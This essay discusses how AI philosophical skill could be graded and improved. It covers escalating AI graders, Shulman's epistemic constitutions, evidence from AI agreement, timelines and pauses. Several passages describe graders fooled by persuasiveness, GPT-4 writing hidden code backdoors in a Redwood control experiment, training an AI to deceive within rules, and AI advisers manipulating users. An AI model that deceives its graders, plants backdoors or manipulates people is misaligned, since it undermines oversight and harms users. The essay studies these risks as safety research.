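Bentham's Bulldog proposes a method he calls the escalating ladder for improving AI philosophy without an answer key. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on them, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. Once some AIs are better at philosophy than most philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders mark how well an AI reasons, whether or not they agree with its conclusion. He allows an exception for conclusions so bad that something must have gone wrong, such as the claim that the Earth is flat.

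The plan works only if each grader can judge work above its own level. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is generally true, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy that well. The same seems to hold in other fields, and he would be a bit surprised if it suddenly stopped being true at some level of ability. The commenter who compared ethics with physics said this was not at all obvious. Parfit is an awkward example, because many philosophers admired his work on ethics but very few accepted its main conclusions. They could recognize his skill without agreeing on whether his arguments succeeded.

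Fin Moorhouse's doubts about AIs evaluating one another apply to every step after the first. He and Bentham's Bulldog also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, according to Forethought's summary of their interview.

A simplified example shows how the ladder could fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a grader chooses the best of ten AIs. Their competence and their persuasiveness vary independently, each along a bell curve with the same spread. The grader tries to mark competence, but persuasiveness affects the mark as well. The table gives the average advantage of the chosen AI over the average candidate, in standard deviations of competence or persuasiveness:

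| What the mark reflects | Competence | Persuasiveness | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ competence, ⅓ persuasiveness | +1.38 | +0.69 | +1.15 |
| ⅓ competence, ⅔ persuasiveness | +0.69 | +1.38 | +1.15 |

The marks rise by the same amount in both rows, and the grader sees only the marks. A grader judging arguments beyond its ability probably relies more on how convincing they sound, so the higher rungs of the ladder could resemble the second row while everyone believes they resemble the first.

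Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the plan could also fail if the ideal Kantian is exactly as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, because the ladder might then produce ever better defenders of both views. He replies that a sufficiently competent philosopher may be able to see that a moral theory is true, just as people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true. The analogy is imperfect because biologists also had evidence from fossils and breeding experiments.

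### Judging work above one's level

Researchers could test the lowest rung of the ladder without knowing any philosophical answers. They could show undergraduates hundreds of pairs of essays by doctoral students, ask them to choose the better essay in each pair, and then ask professors to do the same. If the undergraduates agreed with the professors about as often as the professors agreed with one another, people could probably judge philosophy somewhat above their own level. Scalable oversight researchers use a similar design, in which non-experts judge an AI's work and experts then check their judgements. This test wouldn't work at the top of the ladder, though, because there would be no more expert judges to compare against.

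Experiments on AI debate usually avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. In a common design, two AIs read a passage that the judge can't see and argue about its contents. The judge lacks information that the debaters can supply by quoting the passage. But a philosopher who judges a debate about digital minds may have read everything the debaters have and still be unable to tell which argument is better. Experiments with hidden passages provide little evidence about a judge's ability to do that.

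In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data a model receives has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own computation and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

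The agents handled all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and hastily concluded that no signal would work. Both authors also found the writing very hard to follow.

The agents had asked other AIs for reviews as they worked. One reviewer saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticized. But it mostly returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdicts, and it listed the most serious faults among a lot of minor ones. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

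This offers the ladder some support, since the AI reviewers could find faults that the agents couldn't repair. But Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. Mixing in the original human papers would be an obvious next step. The study also covered only two questions, and the human experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in much the same ways.

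The human experts had spent months on the same questions, so they weren't judging work above their level. Even reviewers at the right level often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues write that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Machine-learning reviewers can at least examine a paper's experiments, so professors of philosophy might well agree even less, which would make them a poor standard for the undergraduates.

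### Shulman's proposal

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a plan that relies less on graders. In Bentham's Bulldog's version, developers train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different *epistemic constitution*, a set of rules for forming beliefs. One set might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might favor simple theories. The developers see which AIs do best in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then ask those AIs the philosophical questions.

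In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explained how researchers might develop such rules. He started from Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model judges answers against principles written in ordinary language. A principle might be to imagine that the two political sides in a dispute had swapped places, or to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Researchers could then measure how much each principle improves an AI's answers to questions with knowable answers.

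Shulman has some evidence that a single rule can make a large difference. In some prestigious journals, only about half of the results hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, and promise to publish it whatever it finds. Shulman says the results of these studies seem to hold up about as often as they should.

He wants the final set of rules to be small and simple, because a long enough list could contain the answers its writers wanted. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to find out whether the rules can stop it. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something similar with code. They had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors, and tested procedures for getting working programs without letting any backdoors through. The procedures helped but weren't perfect.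 However, a programmer can find and demonstrate a backdoor, whereas people may never agree that a moral premise is faulty.

For a harder test, Shulman suggests giving an AI only what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it can anticipate quantum mechanics. This would be closer to philosophy, because the AI would have to find new concepts without decisive evidence. But history has happened only once, so developers would soon run out of independent tests. If they adjust an AI after telling it the truth about quantum mechanics, for example, they have also given it a hint about nuclear weapons.

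Shulman also expects better reasoning about facts to settle some moral disputes. For example, people once argued that women should be barred from certain professions because they didn't want to enter them, but if that were true, a ban would be unnecessary. An AI with good rules would notice this flaw, and its users could see for themselves that the AI was right. Other moral disputes would remain even after everyone agreed on the facts.

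### Two sets of rules that tie

In one hypothetical case, Shulman's test gives no way to choose between the rules of two AIs, which are the same except for one. Before looking at any evidence, the AI with rules A considers the simpler of two rival theories ten times as likely as the other, while the AI with rules B considers them equally likely.

In a forecasting problem, the more complicated theory is right, and each observation is twice as probable under that theory as under the simpler one. After ten observations, the evidence favours the complicated theory by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The AI with rules A then favours it by about 102 to 1, and the AI with rules B by 1,024 to 1. Both are at least 99% sure, so their forecasts are nearly identical. In mathematics, both accept whatever a proof assistant confirms.

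Then someone asks them about a policy that would give well-off people 12 units of welfare and take 10 units from the worst off. According to the simpler of two moral theories, only total welfare counts, so the policy is worth 12 − 10 = 2. According to the more complicated theory, the welfare of the worst off counts double, so the policy is worth 12 − 20 = −8. No observation favours either theory. Each AI therefore keeps its starting odds and averages the two values:

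| | Rules A | Rules B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct forecasting theory | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Mathematical problems solved | 90% | 90% |
| Value of the policy | 10/11 × 2 − 1/11 × 8 ≈ +1.1 | ½ × 2 − ½ × 8 = −3 |
| Advice | adopt it | reject it |

The AIs tie on the checkable questions because the evidence there overwhelms the one rule on which they differ. In ethics, that rule decides the answer. (Averaging also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories, which philosophers dispute.)

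A developer could look for forecasting problems with less evidence. After a single observation, the AI with rules A would still favour the simpler theory by five to one, while the AI with rules B would favour the other by two to one. Over thousands of such problems, one AI would probably forecast better than the other. If the AI with rules A did better, the developer would learn that simple theories tend to be right about things like weather and markets. She would still have to assume that moral truths are simple in the same way, which no forecast could test.

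Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning about checkable questions may differ from good reasoning about uncheckable ones, but he thinks Shulman's plan gets about as close to the right answers as people can. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, one reader asked why people couldn't adjust for the differences by thinking carefully about them, for example by asking whether an AI's rules are plausible in themselves. Someone suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident of. The reader thought this was an improvement but noted that it might just avoid the question of how people should decide which answers are right.

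Such questions could still eliminate some bad rules. Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers know that average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average welfare, is false. One reason is that it implies adding miserable people can improve a world if everyone already there is even more miserable. A developer might reasonably distrust an AI that saw nothing wrong with that. But the AIs in the example could both reject average utilitarianism and still disagree about the policy.

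### Agreement between AIs

When developers have no test for choosing between AIs, they might look for points on which all the AIs agree. Bentham's Bulldog would trust AIs more on subjects where different models and methods converge. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explains why agreement can persuade people who can't check the reasoning. Scientists of many religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived, even though those religions' creation stories conflict. Similarly, if rival political parties each trained an AI to predict events accurately and the AIs agreed on a disputed fact, voters would have a good reason to believe it.

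Agreement among AIs is stronger evidence that their answer is right when their errors are independent. Suppose yes and no seem equally likely beforehand to be the right answer to a moral question, and five AIs each have a 70% chance of answering it correctly. If their errors are independent, there is about a 16.8% chance that all five are right (0.7⁵) and about a 0.2% chance that all five are wrong (0.3⁵). So if they all agree, their answer is almost 99% likely to be right.

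Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five AIs repeat a view from the books they learned from, and that this view also has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is ½ × 70% + ½ × 16.8% ≈ 43.4%. The chance that all five are wrong is ½ × 30% + ½ × 0.2% ≈ 15.1%. If they agree, their answer is now only about 74% likely to be right. Adding more AIs doesn't help. When a hundred of them agree, they are almost certainly repeating the books, and the figure falls to 70%, the same as for a single AI.

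This creates a difficulty for Bentham's Bulldog, who relies on AIs picking up human intuitions from human writing. The more the AIs inherit from the same writing, the less evidence their agreement provides. Giving them different epistemic constitutions would help only partly, since they would be applying different rules to the same inherited judgements. Developers could train some models without any books on a particular moral question and see whether they reached the same view as the others. Agreement would then be better evidence, though it would be hard to remove every trace of the view from novels, laws and religious texts.

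Disagreement between AIs is easier to interpret than agreement. If two AIs contradict each other on a question that has a right answer, at least one is wrong, whatever they learned from. A developer could therefore use disagreement to find out where an AI's philosophy isn't yet reliable, even if agreement couldn't show that it is.

Shared training data would matter less for Carlsmith's goal, since human writing is direct evidence of what humans would endorse. But that writing records what people, mostly those who published, thought at the time. AIs could all agree about what those people believed and still miss what they would have concluded after more thought.

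## What waiting would cost

People may never be able to grade an AI's philosophy perfectly, but on some questions they could still do better by waiting for its help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example that if AI will soon find new drugs much faster, searching for them without it today will make little difference in the long run. Working on a philosophical question now could also make little difference, as long as nobody does anything irreversible before AI can help.

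### Questions with deadlines

When Dai wrote that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, a reader objected to this way of talking about a whole field. The reader thought people may need a particular piece of progress by a particular time, even if they never need a full solution. This suggests a way to sort the questions:

| Question | When people need something | What might be enough by then |
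|---|---|---|
| What counts as manipulation? | Before they rely on very persuasive AI advisers | A standard that the AI can extend to new cases |
| When should an AI commit itself in a bargain? | Before AIs can bind themselves permanently | A rule against permanent commitments |
| Who may claim resources in space? | Before the first lasting claims | A temporary ban |
| Can digital minds suffer? | Before companies make them in large numbers | Cheap precautions |
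| Which theory of population ethics is right? | Before anyone decides how to use distant galaxies | Nothing, if the decision stays open |

For most of these, people can adopt a temporary rule and leave the philosophy for later. The question of manipulation is harder to postpone, because an AI adviser has to choose how to word its advice from the first day.

### Manipulation

Carlsmith thinks AIs could cause an existential catastrophe by systematically manipulating people, even if nobody died. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but people have no good account of when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. They also can't rely on existing customs, because an advanced AI could predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers.

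Suppose a woman asks an AI whether to move her father into a care home. The AI can tell that she will almost certainly move him if it begins with his recent falls, and probably won't if it begins with how much he loves his garden. Everything it would say is true. It could ask which she wants to hear about first, but mentioning the garden in the question may already change her mind. This is one reason Carlsmith doubts that an AI can always just ask.

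The AI could choose the order at random, or tell her what it predicts and why. Developers could adopt rules like these now, without a theory of philosophy. But the AI would still have to decide which facts to include, and telling her she will probably say yes might make her more likely to do so. At some point the AI has to extend the idea of manipulation to a case its designers didn't foresee.

Carlsmith proposes building safe AIs first and using them to work out the more delicate questions. But if those AIs had a slightly wrong idea of manipulation, they could distort the research meant to correct it. A company could reduce this danger by having its early AIs run experiments rather than advise people on what to believe, though it would then get less help with philosophy.

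### Bargains, space and government

Carlsmith also worries about AIs that use the wrong decision theory in negotiations and conflicts. For example, two AIs might have to divide 100 units of a resource, and get nothing if they disagree. One commits to accepting any offer above 20 to avoid disagreement. The other finds out and offers 21, keeping 79.

Later the first AI thinks of a better policy, which is to accept an offer of 21 only 60% of the time. The other AI would then average 79 × 0.6 = 47.4 units by offering 21, less than the 50 it could get from an even split, so it would have no reason to make the low offer. But the first AI has already committed itself, so more intelligence doesn't help it now.

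A ban on permanent commitments would deal with this case if people could enforce it. But an AI might also bind itself by accident. One researcher imagines an AI that promises to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" as having its present rules for forming beliefs but more time to think. If it later decides that those rules are wrong, it would still be committed to using them. An AI with good intentions could make this mistake, and its successors could inherit the commitment.

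Decisions about space may come early too. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that countries would probably make major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes. They suggest countries could agree not to send missions beyond the Solar System without broad international consent. Countries could do this without first settling what anyone should do with other stars.

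The best time for a political deal may be before anyone knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has superintelligent AI, it has little reason to share. A group that uses an earlier AI to seize a country may also control the later, wiser one, in which case nobody else could ask it to undo the damage.

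These are mostly political problems, and a general theory of philosophical method would do little to solve them. Philosophy matters more when AIs advise on the decisions. As Carlsmith notes, good policy may require assigning a reasonable level of confidence to each of several positions, even if nobody knows which is right. An adviser that is wrongly 99% sure that digital minds can't suffer could recommend a treaty that leaves them without protection for decades.

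### Decades of work and the time left

Dai thinks solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, based on comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. The comparison is rough, and philosophers haven't finished with either subject, so it doesn't show that a few decades would be enough.

The shortest forecasts leave almost no time. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the team, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

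They changed their minds mainly because of a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on METR's assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. Most of the tests have clear goals and verifiable results, so the forecast is much better evidence about AI research than about philosophy. AI might automate AI research in 2027 while remaining poor at philosophy, which is the situation Dai fears.

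Ord's *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to be so definite. In March 2026, he gave a median date of 2038 for AI that was doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% chance that it would take between three and 100 years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work.

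Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely too much on neat test problems. He says that real research is messier, and that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that AI agents completed on their own doubled from 23% to 46%, but they still failed at more than half of these tasks. They also did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for running finished models (25%).

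If solving metaphilosophy takes 30 years from 2026, researchers will finish in 2056, 18 years after Ord's median date and 11 years after Erdil's. So even on fairly slow forecasts, they probably won't finish before AI transforms the world. The choice of forecast matters more for deciding which part of the work to attempt than for predicting whether they will finish in time.

### What short timelines favour

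*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that distant problems are hard to see clearly. Someone who works on a specific danger too early may choose the wrong one, or struggle with work that later tools would make easy. Ord thought such work could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. But early work that changes a field's direction or brings in more people might be worth ten times as much.

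Long projects also have to finish before transformative AI arrives. Ord allows about five years for a book to be written, published and noticed, and in 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 20%. A book would then keep about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. Someone who put that chance at 80% would expect the book to keep only 20%, and would have a good reason to choose work that is useful within months, such as fixing a security flaw, over a book on philosophical method.

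A short timeline also shortens the period in which early work on philosophy could matter. If people start relying on persuasive AI advisers in 2028, they can use only what they have learned about manipulation by then. Someone who waits three years to study manipulation will be too late to affect those first advisers.

The reply supports writing a test for manipulation this year, but gives little support to a ten-year search for a general theory. Ord thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue slow projects, because AI may arrive later than they expect. A funder who agrees with him could fund some short projects and some slow ones.

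### One year now or a thousand later

Suppose a researcher spends a year studying what makes advice manipulative, and a few years later 1,000 AIs, each as productive as she is, spend a year on the same question. If she only does a small part of their work in advance, she saves them just under nine hours.

Her year is worth much more if it changes one of these:

- **What people ask.** The AIs might have studied whether users regret taking advice. Because of her work, they also study whether users would object if they knew how the AI had chosen its words.
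- **Whom people trust.** She finds that one model gives persuasive but bad arguments about ethics, so the company assigns the question to another.
- **What people decide beforehand.** A company was about to let its adviser adapt every argument to the user's fears, and her results persuade it to wait.

Suppose that without her work there is a 50% chance that people get a good answer and use it in time. If her work makes one of these changes, the chance rises to 70%. She could instead take a job that would raise the chance of an equally good outcome by 0.1 percentage points.

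| Chance that her year makes such a change | Average gain, in percentage points | Better than the other job? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | no |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | no |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | equal |
| 1% | 0.2 | yes |
| 5% | 1 | yes |

The number of AI researchers hardly affects the table. If there were a million, she would save them about half a minute, but she could still improve the question they were working on.

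A short timeline changes which job is better only if it affects the two jobs differently. If there is a 60% chance that the important decisions come before she finishes studying manipulation, the expected gain from that work falls from 0.2 points to 0.08. The other job, with a gain of 0.1, is then better if it helps immediately. If it also takes a year, its expected gain falls to 0.04, and she should still study manipulation.

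The chance that her work changes anything is hard to estimate. Six years after Dai published his 2019 list of problems for philosophers, he knew of no concrete results from it, so a lone researcher shouldn't assume that anyone will act on her findings. Her chances are better if a company has agreed to run her test before it releases a model. She could also make things worse by giving people a bad definition that they keep using. If a 1% chance of helping comes with a 0.7% chance of doing equal harm, the average gain is only 0.06 points, and the other job is better.

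### A pause or better AI philosophers

People who accept Dai's concern can try to get more time, or try to make AI good at philosophy sooner. Dai discussed this choice in an online exchange that began with William MacAskill's views. MacAskill has estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5% to 10% of what it could be. Dai was surprised that someone so pessimistic would want to pause AI development only after AI reaches human level. MacAskill didn't take part in the exchange, and the person who replied to Dai spoke only for himself.

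That person preferred an international pause in two years to one now. He thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with the problems, and that people have limited opportunities to pause. He also thought a pause shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have produced almost nothing useful.

Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could create the institutions and precedent for another, and researchers could use the time to make the next AIs better at philosophy. Without an early pause, people might pause later, when AIs were already worse at philosophy than at other things. Such AIs might slow philosophy down by producing plausible bad arguments, or by persuading people that their own bad ideas are good.

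The other person accepted that an early pause might make a later one more likely, but worried that it could make one less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. Like Bentham's Bulldog, he expected AI to speed up philosophy more than the experimental sciences, but he agreed that an AI that can't do philosophy properly won't speed it up at all.

Their disagreement greatly affects how long a pause would need to be. If metaphilosophy would take people 30 years on their own, AI that made them ten times as fast would cut this to three years. AI that only doubled their speed would cut it to 15, and AI that halved their speed would extend it to 60. An international pause of two years may be realistic, but one of 60 years almost certainly isn't.

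Other people doubt that a pause would help. One reader of Dai's posts has thought since the early 1990s that countries would never agree to a pause long enough to be useful. Another pointed out that people have been trying for centuries to solve some of the problems on Dai's list, such as how to make sure agents serve the people they work for, so another decade might not be enough.

Making AI better at philosophy doesn't require agreement between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting data on a subject in advance, preparing well-defined questions, and building software that helps an AI work through them. They also want governments to remove rules that would stop officials from using good AI advice once it is available.

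MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the period of rapid AI progress earlier, so that it lasts longer and the fastest part is easier to manage. People would have more time to use good AI advice before the hardest decisions. This is nearly the opposite of Dai's proposal, and it would be a serious mistake if the early AIs gave bad advice.

Work on AI's philosophical competence is probably the better choice for someone with a year to spend, because it would be useful with or without a pause. A campaign for a pause needs many more people to succeed, but a pause would protect us even if AI turns out to be no help with philosophy. The two efforts conflict only if people treat modest progress on competence as a reason not to pause.

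### Partial solutions and overconfidence

Dai thinks early AI safety researchers made a clear mistake by not stressing that they might not solve alignment in time without a long pause. Some of them now support a pause, but he says they haven't publicly acknowledged the mistake, and he fears others will repeat it with AI welfare, concentration of power and manipulation.

He thinks that people tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, and that researchers whose careers depended on their solutions would find it even harder to admit that a pause was needed.

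One reader replied that there will be no consensus for a pause whatever researchers believe. If so, overconfident researchers would do less damage than Dai fears. But they could still mislead a single company, which doesn't need a consensus to delay its own product. For example, a company might test an AI adviser for manipulation, get a good score, and release a product it would otherwise have held back. Even if the researcher who wrote the test knew that it covered only simple cases, she would have helped make the company confident enough to release the adviser.

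She could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the cases her test doesn't cover before the company runs it. She could also ask the company to say in advance what score would make it delay the release. If it refuses, she will know that her test probably can't delay the release.
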